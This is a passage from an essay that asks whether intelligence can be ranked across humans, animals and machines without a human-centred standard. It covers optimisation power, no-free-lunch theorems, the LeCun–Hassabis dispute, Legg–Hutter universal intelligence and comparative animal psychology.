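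Even if we agreed on the resources, dividing bits by resources would give strange results. Yudkowsky compares a mind that gets 40 bits from a trillion computing steps with one that gets 80 bits from two trillion. Both get the same number of bits per step, but an 80-bit target is about a trillion times smaller than a 40-bit one. A blind search needs twice as many tries for each extra bit, so doubling its steps would, on average, take it only from 40 bits to 41. The mind that reached 80 must be using a much better search method.

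Yudkowsky admits dividing by resources is "handwaving". He says he may have to settle for a partial ordering, in which one mind ranks above another if it does better with the same resources. That seems right, and the ranking would still be neutral for the pairs it covered. The economist Robin Hanson doubted that dividing by resources made sense. He preferred to study how an agent's output changes with each input, though he thought it would be hard to say which input was the agent's "intelligence".

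Hanson had already commented on *Measuring Optimization Power* that wealth and power also allow people to achieve unlikely goals. Another reader answered that wealth is a way of outsourcing intelligence, because someone who buys a phone uses the cleverness of the engineers who designed it. This is partly true, but it gives us no reason to call the buyer clever. An unintelligent person who inherits a fortune can achieve many goals that a clever person without money can't.

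Muehlhauser and Salamon are right that the definition contains no human goals. Under it, an elephant would not count as less intelligent for failing to write sonnets, or a human for having a short nose. But it still needs outcomes, weights, domains and resources, and a critic can fairly ask why we should choose one set of them over another.

### The argument from power

We might be able to avoid choosing goals by looking for things that are useful for almost any goal. Nearly every activity takes energy and materials, for example, and it helps to be able to predict what will happen and to act in more places. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "instrumental convergence" to mean that agents with very different final goals would have reason to pursue many of the same means. If this is right, the abilities that provide those means matter from nearly every point of view, including the elephant's.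 An elephant may have no interest in engineering, but in a drought it would be better off if it could pump water from deep underground.

In some cases the argument needs no assumption about goals. If Ann can bring about every outcome that Bob can, and others besides, then she can achieve any goal at least as well as he can. But like the similar test for breadth of learning, this test leaves many pairs of agents unranked.

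If Ann and Bob can each do things the other can't, which of them is better placed depends on the goal. Suppose Ann can bring about 512 of 1,024 possible outcomes and Bob can bring about 32 others. If we pick a favourite outcome at random, again giving each outcome equal weight, Ann has a one in two chance of being able to achieve it and Bob has a one in 32 chance. But some goals still favour Bob, just as a monk who has taken a vow of poverty gains nothing from a gold mine, so the argument holds only for *almost* any goal.

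Having a large effect is also different from having power in this sense. The asteroid that struck the Earth 66 million years ago changed the planet more than any animal had, but it could not have done anything else. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about a pile of uranium bricks. If you push a neutron-absorbing rod into the pile, the bricks won't try to push it back out, whereas a rational agent will look for a way round an obstacle. Power is evidence of intelligence only if the agent can use it to reach different outcomes when it wants different things. It is better evidence if the agent worked out how to get the power rather than inheriting it.

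### Spaceflight, computers and sonnets

The Moon landing, the computer and the sonnet fare very differently by this standard.

Computers are useful for the widest range of goals. Given enough time and memory, a general-purpose computer can carry out any calculation that can be written as a program, whether the program predicts the weather, finds fish or designs a better sensor for smells. A dolphin could not use a keyboard, but dolphins that could build computers suited to their own bodies would find them useful for most of what dolphins do.

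Spaceflight serves some goals that are peculiar to humans and others that are not. Planting a flag on the Moon mattered to people because two states were competing, and an elephant would have little reason to care about it. The ability to send things into space is much more widely useful. Satellites help people forecast storms and find their way. In 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid called Dimorphos and shortened its orbit around a larger one by about half an hour. Even an animal with no interest in exploration would have good reason to want an asteroid diverted if it were heading for Earth.

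Sonnets do worst because they need an audience that knows the language, hears the rhythm and cares about love or death in roughly the way people do. A honeybee's waggle dance, which shows other bees the direction and distance to food, is just as useless to anyone who isn't a bee. Poems can move people, who control a lot of energy and materials, but this makes a sonnet useful only in a world that already has humans.

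The skills needed to write a sonnet may be more valuable than the sonnet itself. A poet has to use language very precisely and guess how someone else will react, and both abilities help people cooperate on projects unrelated to poetry. But an instruction manual would be a better way to show a sceptical non-human, such as an elephant, what those abilities are good for.

So the objection that humans chose the list to suit themselves is largely correct for sonnets, partly correct for the Moon landing, and weak for computers.

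### Quantum mechanics

In *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, Pothos and Widdows (2025) call our scientific, cultural and artistic achievements the ultimate outcomes of human intelligence and propose using them as a guide to whether chatbots are intelligent. They ask what about our minds enabled us to invent quantum mechanics. They also say that people have appropriated the notion of general intelligence to mean human intelligence, and that there can be general intelligence unlike ours, so they are not trying to defend a human standard.

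Their list puts science and art together, but the argument from power gives a reason to separate them. A symphony is of no use to a creature that doesn't enjoy music. Quantum mechanics correctly predicts the colours of light that hydrogen gives off, which are the same for everybody. Engineers also use it to design transistors and lasers, which people use for purposes the theory's inventors never considered. We can therefore count quantum mechanics as a great achievement without relying on human taste.

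The way we express quantum mechanics may still be human. Pothos and Widdows point out that some of its basic ideas, such as waves and particles, extend ideas that come from having bodies. The parts that people find most baffling, such as superposition, have no counterpart in bodily experience. Physicists with a different kind of body might start from other pictures and be baffled by other things, but if their theory worked, it would have to make the same predictions about hydrogen. They might also have found it easy to develop. Quantum mechanics is good evidence of what human minds can do, but how impressive it is depends on how hard it was to develop, which we can judge only from our own experience.

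### Deutsch on explanation

The physicist David Deutsch makes an extreme version of the argument from power. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that any physical transformation is either forbidden by the laws of physics or achievable by someone with the right knowledge. He reasons that if no knowledge could bring about some transformation, that impossibility would itself be a regularity in nature, and so a law of physics.

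Genes contain much practical knowledge, but natural selection can put it there only by trying things out in places where the organism's ancestors lived. Nothing has ever lived between the galaxies, yet Deutsch thinks that someone who understood enough physics could collect the thin gas there, turn it into other elements and build a place to live. Doing this requires explanations, meaning accounts of what the world is like and why, because they can apply to places that nobody has visited. He concludes that any beings who can create explanations matter on a cosmic scale, whether they are humans, aliens or machines.

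David Deutsch's best example is the Sun, which he discusses in *The Fabric of Reality* (1997). Astronomers expect it to swell into a red giant in about five billion years, but their prediction assumes that nobody will interfere. If our descendants are still here and know how to remove matter from the Sun, they may prevent this. An astronomer in another galaxy predicting the Sun's colour in the distant future would need to know what people on Earth will learn and want, but could ignore the geology of Venus.

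Deutsch needs only the physical claim here, since a species with no interest in stars could still agree about what had changed them. That claim does not show that size makes something important, and a critic could say that Deutsch values influence over stars as others value poems.

The claim about explanation is more open to question, because people have often gained power over things before they could explain them. Pothos and Widdows describe how Newcomen's steam engines were pumping water out of mines from the early 1700s, while scientists developed the theory of heat and work between the 1820s and the 1860s, partly to understand such engines. They also list inventions such as fermentation, wheels and metalworking to show that written science is only one path to invention. Deutsch can answer that the inventors had rough explanations of their own. His case is stronger for radio. Maxwell's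 theory of the 1860s predicted waves that no human sense could detect, and Hertz produced them in the 1880s. Tinkering alone would probably not have led him to look for them.

Deutsch also believes that the ability to explain is universal, so whoever has it can in principle understand anything that can be understood. But if Nagel is right that reality may contain things humans could never conceive, there may be transformations for which we can never acquire the right knowledge. And because Deutsch treats the ability as something a species either has or lacks, his standard separates humans from all other known species but is little help in ranking those others, such as crows and mice, by intelligence.

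Humans have also had almost no effect beyond the Earth so far, and some much simpler organisms have changed the Earth more than humans have. Over two billion years ago, cyanobacteria began to fill the atmosphere with oxygen, a change that astronomers on a distant planet could detect with a good enough telescope. The bacteria did this without explaining anything, and they could not have produced a different gas if oxygen had turned out to be bad for them, whereas people can at least debate what to put into the air.

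### Biomass, range and persistence

The example of cyanobacteria suggests a different way to compare species, by how well they have done as living things. *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) estimates how much carbon each group of organisms contains. Of about 550 billion tonnes in all life, plants contain about 450 billion, bacteria 70 billion and animals 2 billion. Humans contain about 0.06 billion tonnes, so plants contain about 7,500 times as much carbon as we do.

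This comparison is between one species and hundreds of thousands. It would be fairer to compare humans with Antarctic krill, a single species of small shrimp-like animal that contains about 0.05 billion tonnes. Humans look more successful among mammals. Livestock, mostly cattle and pigs, contain about 0.1 billion tonnes and all wild mammals about 0.007 billion, so humans and their livestock make up about 96 per cent of the mammal total.

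The livestock figure also shows what is wrong with biomass as a measure of intelligence. The total mass of cattle is huge because humans breed and feed them, not because cattle are clever. A species' biomass doesn't show whether it solved a problem itself or benefited from another species' solution.

If success is measured by persistence, other species do better than humans. Hoffmann (2023), in *Fighting human hubris*, writes that intelligence correlates only superficially, and perhaps negatively, with most measures of evolutionary success. He notes that human species have existed for less than three million years, while the oldest fairly clear octopus fossil is about 240 million years old. In a footnote, he reports a reviewer's objection that "octopus" may be a much broader term than "human", and that apes or primates might be a more reasonable comparison.

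Hoffmann has a better reason than most for connecting survival with intelligence, because he accepts Sternberg's view that nearly all definitions of intelligence involve the ability to adapt to the environment. He cites climate change and nuclear war as signs that humans as a whole are bad at adapting. But "adapt" has two meanings. A person who moves to a cold country adapts by buying a coat. A population of bacteria adapts to an antibiotic when most of its members die and the resistant ones multiply, without any bacterium having to learn anything. Long survival may show only the second kind of adaptation.

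Pothos and Widdows make a similar distinction between individuals and species. Pigeons can find their way home over more than 100 kilometres, but Pothos and Widdows would not call an individual pigeon intelligent for doing so, any more than they would a person for learning to walk. They speak instead of species-level intelligence, which evolution has produced. If we call evolution itself intelligent, it is inefficient by Yudkowsky's definition. He thinks that human engineers with 3.85 billion years and as many experiments would have made far better products than biology has, though this can't be tested.

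Biological success is also a strange standard for anyone who began by judging agents by their own goals, because agents may not be aiming for it. A couple who decide not to have children have not failed at anything they were trying to do, and as far as anyone can tell, krill do not want the total mass of krill to increase.

Hoffmann's worry about nuclear war is a serious problem for that approach. Each government may get the weapons it wants, and the result may be a war that none of them wants. Humanity has no single order of preference by which to judge the outcome. We can say that individual people are good at getting what they want and still doubt whether the species is, and greater power makes the mistakes worse.

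Geographic range comes closest to measuring intelligence, at least in some cases. Microbes live in more kinds of places than humans do, including rock deep underground, but they are many different species, each of which inherited what it needs to live in its own habitat. Humans spread from Africa to the Arctic and the Pacific islands as one species within tens of thousands of years, with only small changes to their bodies. They must have learned most of what they needed, such as how to sew warm clothes and build boats. When animals move into new environments faster than their genes can change, learning is a likely explanation, but not the only one. Brown rats have also reached most of the world, largely by travelling on our ships and eating our food.

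## Averaging over all possible problems

Breadth of learning and optimisation power both depend on somebody's choice of domains, outcomes or weights. One way to avoid choosing is to test a mind on every possible problem and average the results, so that no species' favourite problems are left out. But if every problem counts equally, every mind gets the same average.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

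Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved this for methods of search. Imagine a row of closed boxes with a number in each, and someone who wants to find a low number. She opens one box at a time and uses what she has already seen to decide which to open next. A problem, in this setting, is one way of filling the boxes. If there are finitely many boxes and finitely many numbers that could be in them, there are finitely many problems, and we can add up the results for all of them. Wolpert and Macready showed that the total is the same for any two methods:

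Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂)

Each sum runs over every problem f. Here m is the number of boxes she has opened, d is the list of numbers she found in them, and a₁ and a₂ are the two methods. Averaged over all problems, any given list is equally likely with either method, so both methods get the same average score however we score the lists. A method that looks for low numbers does no better on average than one that opens boxes at random or one that looks for high numbers.

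The theorem assumes that the searcher knows nothing about the boxes except what she has found by opening them, and that opening the same box twice counts only once. Her score depends on the numbers she found, not on how long she spent thinking. The most important condition is that every way of filling the boxes counts equally, including the vast majority that follow no pattern.

A similar result holds for prediction. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates it with an example about oatmeal. On each of three mornings, someone guesses whether the oatmeal will be tasty (T) or not (N), knowing only how it tasted on earlier mornings. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible methods of guessing. The table shows how many guesses three of these methods get right, all of which guess "tasty" on the first day.

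| History | Always guess "tasty" | Guess the same as yesterday | Guess the opposite of yesterday |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTT | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| TTN | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| TNT | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| TNN | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| NTT | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| NTN | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| NNT | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| NNN | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 12 | 12 | 12 |

Each of these methods gets 12 of its 24 guesses right, as do the other 125. Every method gets all three guesses right in one history, two right in three histories, one right in three, and none right in one. If all eight histories are equally likely, whether breakfast is oatmeal is like a fair coin toss each day, so knowing Monday's breakfast doesn't help us predict Tuesday's.

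Now suppose that each breakfast has a 90 per cent chance of being like the one before. Copying yesterday's result now beats the other two methods, because breakfasts tend to repeat. If the first day is still a coin toss, copying gets 2.3 guesses out of three right on average, compared with 1.5 for always saying "tasty" and 0.7 for saying the opposite of yesterday.

Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, describes this as alignment. A method's performance depends on how well it fits the distribution of problems it meets, meaning how likely each one is. He warns against reading the theorems as advice to treat all problems as equally likely. Sterkenburg and Grünwald go further and argue that giving every possible history the same probability amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. They conclude from the theorems that any method that works from data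 alone must have some built-in bias, so no such method can be a universal learner.

We have some reason to set the theorem aside, since the real world isn't a fair coin. Igel and Toussaint discuss a sharper version of the theorem, in which all search methods have the same average performance on a set of problems if and only if the set is closed under permutation. This means that if a problem is in the set, so is every problem we could make by shuffling the contents of its boxes. Such sets are extremely rare. With three boxes that can each be full or empty, only 15 of the 255 possible sets of problems qualify, and with five boxes, only 63 of about 4.3 billion do.

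Wolpert points out, however, that even if we know some search methods do better than others, showing that real problems are unevenly distributed does not by itself tell us which method to use. He also proves that all search methods again perform equally well when we average over all possible distributions of problems instead of all possible problems.

So we can't call one mind better than another on average without saying something about which problems are likely, or which count for more. This supports critics of general intelligence, who have long argued that somebody has to choose the weights. Still, the weights need not come from what a species values. They can come from how often different problems occur in the world, which anyone living in it can discover.

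### LeCun and Hassabis

In December 2025 the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that there is "no such thing as general intelligence" and that human generality is an illusion. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports both sides.

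LeCun had given a fuller version of his argument in an earlier interview, AI Podcast's *Yann LeCun*. About a million nerve fibres leave each eye. Suppose each fibre is either on or off, and the brain's task is to answer yes or no to every pattern of fibres, as it might when recognising a face. Two fibres can form four patterns, and there are 16 ways to assign a yes or no to each pattern, so there are 16 possible tasks. Three fibres give eight patterns and 256 tasks. A million fibres give 2^1,000,000 patterns, a number with about 301,000 digits. The number of possible tasks is 2 raised to the power of that number. LeCun says our visual system can perform only a tiny fraction of them, and concludes that we are "ridiculously specialized".

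Humans can master only a tiny fraction of these tasks, and the same would be true of anything else. A memory would need 2^1,000,000 bits to have a different state for each task, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. If this makes humans ridiculously specialised, then bees and the largest computer anyone could build are too, and the word no longer helps us compare them. Almost all of the tasks have no rule much shorter than a complete list of the answers, so the only way to master such a task is to memorise the list.

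LeCun's other example in the interview is better. He imagines cutting someone's optic nerve and inserting a device that scrambles the fibres, always in the same way. Neighbouring points in the world would now send their signals to distant parts of the visual cortex. Because neurons there connect mainly to their neighbours, LeCun is sure that the person would never learn to see as well as other people do, even if the operation took place in infancy. But the scrambled signals would still have a pattern. Neighbouring points in a scene tend to be similarly bright, so a computer could work out which fibres belong together by recording which ones tend to fire together. If LeCun is right, the brain would do badly at something a different learner could do well.

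That would be good evidence that human vision is specialised, but not that it is specialised for human concerns. The brain is assuming here that things close together in space are related, which is also true for elephants, octopuses and anything else that has to find its way around.

LeCun also thinks we feel general because we can't imagine the tasks we are missing. For example, we can describe a gas by its pressure and temperature, but these are only a tiny part of the full information about it, which would include the position and momentum of every molecule. There might be some strong structure in how the molecules move that we are not equipped to perceive. This is a fair warning, though physicists learned about the molecules without being able to perceive them.

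Hassabis grants that any finite system has to specialise to some extent in the problems it meets. But he says that human brains are approximately Turing machines, which are simple theoretical computers that can carry out any calculation a program can describe, given unlimited time and memory. He says that such a system can in principle learn anything computable if it has enough time, memory and data.

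This standard is too low. A laptop with unlimited memory could also carry out any calculation, but it would be following a program somebody else had written, whereas learning includes finding the program. Being able to find it eventually is not enough either, because a machine that tried every program in turn would do so, and few people would call that machine intelligent. Minds differ in how much they can learn in a reasonable time, and the phrase "given enough time" hides this difference.

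LeCun also said that humans "suck" at chess because we don't have enough memory to explore many lines of play at once. Hassabis answered that it was amazing that humans had invented chess at all, along with science and the 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. This is a better argument than the one about Turing machines, but it again relies on breadth of learning, and someone still has to decide how much chess and the 747 should count.

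LeCun and three colleagues replied at greater length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They deny that they have confused general with universal intelligence, and say that humans have neither. Even if brains are roughly Turing machines, which they consider far from obvious, real people have limited time, memory and attention. They also say it is circular to define generality in human terms and then hold up humans as the model of it. As an example, they write that Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the greatest chess player of all time, is "not objectively good at chess". He is good for a human, but ordinary computers now play much better.

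They are right that Carlsen's reputation depends on a comparison with people. But strength at chess is a poor guide to generality, as Deep Blue showed. Goldfeder and colleagues more or less agree. They accept that humans adapt very well within the range of tasks we evolved for. They also want AI researchers to aim for adaptability, which includes how quickly a system learns new tasks and how many it can learn, but they refuse to call it "general".

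Much of the dispute is therefore about what "general" means. LeCun measures humans against all possible tasks, a standard nobody could meet, while Hassabis measures them by what they could do with unlimited time, which makes it hard to do badly. Neither measure shows whether humans are more general than crows. Goldfeder and colleagues propose a new goal for the field, a system that can learn to exceed humans at anything important we can do and fill in the gaps in our skills, but someone would have to decide what is important. LeCun still held his view in February 2026, when he told the AI Impact Summit that humans are "extremely specialised" and terrible at many things that computers do well, such as route planning, according to Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*.

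### Universal intelligence

The term "universal intelligence" comes from a measure that Legg and Hutter devised. They wanted to compare humans, dogs, flies, robots and chatbots, so they looked for a definition that didn't assume particular senses, surroundings or goals. Their measure still tests a mind on every problem, but it gives some problems more weight than others.

Since nobody can explain to a dog what a test is for, experimenters guide it with food. Legg and Hutter treat every agent in this way. At each step the environment gives the agent something to observe and a reward, which may be zero, and the agent then chooses an action. An agent's universal intelligence is

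Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. The sum runs over every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward can't exceed 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that simulates μ, and 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight given to μ. An environment whose shortest program is three bits long has a weight of 1/8. At six bits the weight is 1/64, and at a hundred bits it is less than 10^−30.

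This formula contains no list of human achievements, or even of domains. Writing sonnets or having a long nose counts only if it helps to earn rewards in some environment. Unlike optimisation power, the measure doesn't depend on finding out what an agent wants, since the environments supply the rewards. Legg and Hutter acknowledge a drawback, which is that an agent has to discover what earns a reward as well as how to do it, and its score doesn't separate the two.

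The preference for simple environments is the part that needs defending. Legg and Hutter find the same preference in human intelligence tests. In Raven's progressive matrices, for example, people see a sequence of shapes and choose the one that comes next. We could invent a rule to justify any of the answers, but the correct answer is the one that continues the simplest pattern. This preference for the simplest explanation that fits is called Occam's razor. Legg and Hutter have partly written a habit of human test-setters into their formula, but the habit isn't arbitrary. The world has simple regularities, such as the sun rising every day, and a creature that always expected the most complicated continuation would not survive long in it.

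*No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) shows mathematically that if simple problems are more likely than complicated ones, the no-free-lunch result fails and some methods are better than others. The paper calls this bias towards simplicity universal, because it doesn't favour any one class of structured problems over another. It also shows that some methods do very well on all structured classification problems, though they are computable only in the limit. A program could get closer and closer to the right answer without ever being able to confirm that it had reached it.

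Wolpert thinks these attempts to refute his theorem just assume a particular distribution of problems, here one that favours short programs, and then show that some methods do better under it. He is right that this is an assumption, but it is less specific to humans than a taste for spaceflight is. Without any assumption about the distribution, no one can say that a human predicts better than a coin toss.

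Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that Legg and Hutter's definition isn't feasible, because no agent with finite resources can do well in so many environments. An agent that spread a fixed amount of energy over infinitely many tasks would have almost none for each. This would be a good objection to an average that weighted all environments equally. But Legg and Hutter's weights have a finite total, so a finite number of environments account for at least 99 per cent of it. An agent could concentrate on those and lose very little. A measure can also be useful even if nothing reaches the top of its scale.

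A more serious practical problem is that no program can calculate K for every environment, so we can only approximate the measure. Legg and Hutter themselves say that turning it into an effective test would mean overcoming practical challenges.

### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. If a language has a built-in command that sets up a game of chess, a program for a world that consists of playing chess could be a single word. In another language, the programmer would have to spell out the board, the pieces and the rules. K is therefore always relative to some universal computer, called the reference machine, which users of the measure have to choose by convention.

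This matters because the weights can decide which agent scores higher. Suppose there are only two environments, a maze and a guessing game, and two agents. The explorer expects a reward of 0.9 in the maze and 0.1 in the guessing game. The guesser expects 0.2 in the maze and 0.8 in the guessing game. On one reference machine, the maze takes three bits to describe and the guessing game takes six. On another, these lengths are swapped.

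| Reference machine | Weight of maze | Weight of guessing game | Explorer's score | Guesser's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze has the shorter program | 1/8 | 1/64 | 0.114 | 0.038 |
| Guessing game has the shorter program | 1/64 | 1/8 | 0.027 | 0.103 |

The explorer scores about three times as much as the guesser if the maze has the shorter program, but the guesser scores nearly four times as much as the explorer if the guessing game has the shorter one. Both agents behave the same way in both cases, and the length of each program changes by only three bits.

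The choice of machine arguably doesn't matter much, because any universal computer can imitate any other by first loading an interpreter, a program that translates the other machine's instructions into its own. So moving to a new machine can lengthen the shortest program for an environment by at most the length of the interpreter, however complicated the environment is. If the interpreter is a thousand bits long and the program is a billion, the added length is negligible.

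This is reassuring for many uses of program length, but not for this one. Every extra bit halves an environment's weight, so a hundred-bit interpreter could change a weight by a factor of about 10^30. The formula also gives most of its weight to environments with very short programs, for which the length of an interpreter is significant.

In 2015 Hutter and Jan Leike proved that for any agent whose behaviour a computer could reproduce, however stupid, there is a reference machine on which it scores as close as we like to the highest possible score. AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, by definition gets the highest possible score on the reference machine it uses, but they showed that on some other machine its score is as close as we like to the lowest possible. They concluded that intelligence measured this way is entirely subjective.

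Consider, for example, a device that only presses a left-hand button, and a world that rewards an agent for doing so. The world gives a total reward of 1, a little at a time, as long as the agent keeps pressing that button, and stops for ever as soon as the agent presses anything else. We can build a reference machine on which this world has a one-bit program and every other world's program is 50 bits longer than before. The button-pusher then scores at least 1/2. All the other worlds together have a weight of less than 10^−15, so no agent can beat the button-pusher by more than that. An agent that tried the right-hand button early on, to see what it did, would do much worse.

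The reference machine in this example is still universal in the technical sense, since it can run any program, and Legg and Hutter's formula allows it. In principle, each species could have a reference machine on which it scored at or near the top, provided that a computer could reproduce its behaviour. This is premise 3 of the objection in mathematical form, with reference machines in place of lists of achievements.

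When other standards had trouble with how to weight problems, it helped to rank one mind above another only if it did at least as well at everything and better at something. Leike and Hutter proved that this test fails when applied across all computable environments. If two agents ever behave differently, some computable environment rewards what one does and punishes what the other does. The test therefore doesn't rank humans above bees, or any agent above another.

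### Natural machines and narrower sets of environments

An obvious reply is that nobody would choose the button-pusher's machine, whose only purpose is to make one silly agent look clever. Leike and Hutter proved that such perverse machines exist, but they didn't prove that reasonable machines would rank agents differently from one another. If we used only natural machines, with no favoured worlds built in, humans might always score well above button-pushers.

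It is hard to say what makes a machine natural. We could prefer machines with short descriptions, but then we would have to choose a language for the descriptions. In 2010, the physicist Markus Müller reasoned that unnatural computers should be hard to imitate, so he studied what would happen if computers kept imitating one another at random. If each computer had appeared with a stable frequency in the long run, the frequencies would have shown which computers were natural, without anyone having to choose. He proved that no such frequencies exist for the set of all computers, though the method may help with smaller sets.

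Our sense of what is natural may not help much either. Programming languages that seem natural to us have short commands for things human programmers often want to do. A language designed by elephants might have a short command for comparing two smells.

We could also ignore program length and weight environments by how common they are in the actual universe. This follows Wolpert's idea of alignment, and humans and elephants could agree on the weights if they knew the facts. But most of the universe is nearly empty space, where no animal could do anything. If we consider only places where something lives, most of the weight might go to the sea or to rock deep underground, where humans and elephants would both do badly.

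It is more practical to use a smaller set of environments. If the set contained only the maze and the guessing game, an agent with expected scores of 0.95 in the maze and 0.85 in the guessing game would beat both the explorer and the guesser, whatever the weights. So the fix that fails for all computable environments can work for a limited set. But somebody has to choose the set, and some researchers, such as François Chollet, would rather adopt a human frame of reference openly.

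Dowe and Hernández-Orallo describe a test that takes this practical route. Its designers select environments in which good and bad agents are likely to score differently. The test starts with very simple environments and gets harder and faster as the subject does better. The result depends on the complexity and speed the subject can cope with, so the test doesn't need to average over every possible problem.

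### Humans against a simple learning program

In 2011 Javier Insa-Cabrera and colleagues, including Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, tried out a prototype of this test on people and on a computer program. In each exercise the subject moves around a small set of connected cells. Two other agents, Good and Evil, also move around, and Good leaves positive rewards behind while Evil leaves negative ones. They otherwise behave alike, so a subject that wanders at random gets an average reward of zero. To do well, it has to work out the pattern of their movements and stay near Good. The people and the program did the same exercises, with an interface suited to each.

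The program used Q-learning, a standard method in which a machine keeps a table of estimates of how good each action is in each situation and corrects them as rewards come in. It is very far from a general mind. It has no concept of space or of other agents, and nothing it learns in one exercise helps it in the next.

The people did not clearly beat it. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo offer several explanations. The prototype didn't adapt its difficulty to the subject, the patterns were simple, and the range of environments was narrow. There was no noise (random disturbance that the subject has to learn to ignore), and no exercise tested social behaviour. They conclude that the test may well be universal, in that anyone can take it, but does not measure intelligence properly.

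All of these explanations are plausible. A table is an excellent way to learn in a world with a handful of situations. It becomes useless only when there are far too many to list, as in chess or a kitchen. People also had to work out what the exercise was about, and may have looked for clever rules that weren't there.

A critic of general intelligence would point out that nobody would have looked for faults in the test if humans had won easily. If we call a test faulty whenever humans fail to come first, humans are still the standard, however abstract the exercises are.

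Dowe and Hernández-Orallo have a reasonable defence. Someone whose new thermometer gave the same reading for ice and boiling water would blame the thermometer, and there is plenty of evidence from outside the test that the people could learn things the program couldn't, such as how to play the guitar. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo can also check the faults on their list without knowing the scores, for example by looking for noise in the exercises. The harder case would be a test with all of these faults fixed on which people and a simple program still got the same score, because its designers would have to decide whether to believe the result.

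## What comparing animal minds has shown

When humans do not come first on an intelligence test, someone has to decide whether the test is at fault. Animal psychologists have faced the opposite case for over a century, when animals fail at things humans find easy. An animal may fail because it lacks the ability or because the test suits human eyes and hands. Psychologists can often find out which by changing the test and trying again.

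### The ladder of nature

Aristotle ranked living things in a single series, with plants near the bottom and humans above all other animals. Later scholars called it the *scala naturae*, or ladder of nature, and psychologists were still using a version of it long after Darwin. In the 1960s M. E. Bitterman gave similar learning problems to fish, turtles, pigeons and rats. In one, an animal learned which of two choices brought food, and then Bitterman repeatedly switched the food from one choice to the other. Rats adjusted faster with each switch, but fish didn't improve. Turtles behaved like rats when the choices differed in position and like fish when they differed in appearance. Bitterman described such results as stages on a scale rising from one kind of animal to the next.

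William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell attacked this way of thinking in 1969, in a paper subtitled "Why There Is No Theory in Comparative Psychology". They objected that evolution produces a branching tree, so living species do not form a single line. As Russ Dewey explains in an online psychology textbook, cats did not descend from rats, or humans from chimpanzees. Each species has evolved separately for millions of years, so there is no reason to expect their minds to form a smooth progression in which a slightly smarter rat would think like a cat and a smart monkey like a dull human.

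The paper had a large effect on the field. Tolman (1989) recalls that by 1971 another psychologist, Lockard, was announcing the "fall of comparative psychology". Greenberg later defended a modified ladder based on T. C. Schneirla's levels of organisation, and argued that complexity can still indicate evolutionary progress.

Hodos and Campbell were right about ancestry, but species can be ranked even if none of them descended from another. We can rank cheetahs, horses and tortoises by top speed, and we could rank fish, turtles and rats by how quickly they adjust when the food moves. Bitterman's turtles are a bigger problem for such a ranking, because they matched the rats on one version of the task and the fish on another.

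### Macphail's null hypothesis

In the 1980s, the psychologist Euan Macphail proposed that there are "no differences, either qualitative or quantitative, among vertebrates" in intelligence (quoted in *The Comparative Psychology of Intelligence*, 2021). He made an exception for humans, whose advantage he attributed to language. He called the proposal a null hypothesis, meaning that we should assume there is no difference until the evidence forces us to conclude otherwise.

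Macphail argued that experimenters had never properly ruled out what he called contextual variables. A goldfish that fails a task may be unable to see the signals or make the required movement, or may not want the food. In *Vertebrate Intelligence*, he considered two reasons why researchers might have failed to demonstrate a difference in intelligence even if one existed. They might have exaggerated the importance of contextual variables, or each species might have learning mechanisms so fitted to its own way of life that comparing them makes no sense. He found no convincing evidence for either and concluded that there might be no differences.

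Critics of human-centred rankings may welcome part of Macphail's hypothesis, because if he is right, it is a mistake to rank chimpanzees above mice and mice above goldfish. But under his hypothesis, humans still rank above all other vertebrates, which are equal to one another.

Failing to find a difference is poor evidence that there is none, especially in small studies. Journals have also been reluctant to publish experiments in which animals failed, so clear failures are underreported. It is hard to see what could refute the hypothesis, since its defenders can always suggest another contextual variable. Experimenters can test each suggestion, for instance by checking whether hungrier fish do better, but they cannot test every possible one.

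Evidence against the hypothesis has nonetheless accumulated. Not all the vertebrates tested can learn to recognise a particular number of objects regardless of the objects' size and arrangement, and accuracy varies among those that can. *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence* (2020) uses recent work on birds to argue that species differ in intelligence and that some of their intelligent behaviour involves more than learning associations.

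*Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?* (2020) accepts half of the hypothesis, finding differences of degree but not of kind among nonhuman vertebrates. The main difference is how far an experimenter has to allow for contextual variables before the animal succeeds. On this view, a goldfish might be able to learn much of what a monkey learns, but only if the experimenter allows for all of these variables.

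This proposal is ingenious because it turns the usual excuse for an animal's failure, that the test didn't suit it, into a measure of its intelligence. An ability that works in many conditions is more general than one that works in a few. But humans design the first version of most tests. An animal that needs many adjustments to the test may be less flexible, or may just have senses and a body less like the experimenter's.

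### Elephants, sticks and boxes

Early in the twentieth century, Wolfgang Köhler hung bananas out of chimpanzees' reach, and some of the chimpanzees suddenly fetched a stick or a box without trial and error. Psychologists call this insight. Elephants have large brains and are good with tools, but they used to fail such tests, and some researchers suggested that elephants' widely spaced neurons made them slow to process information.

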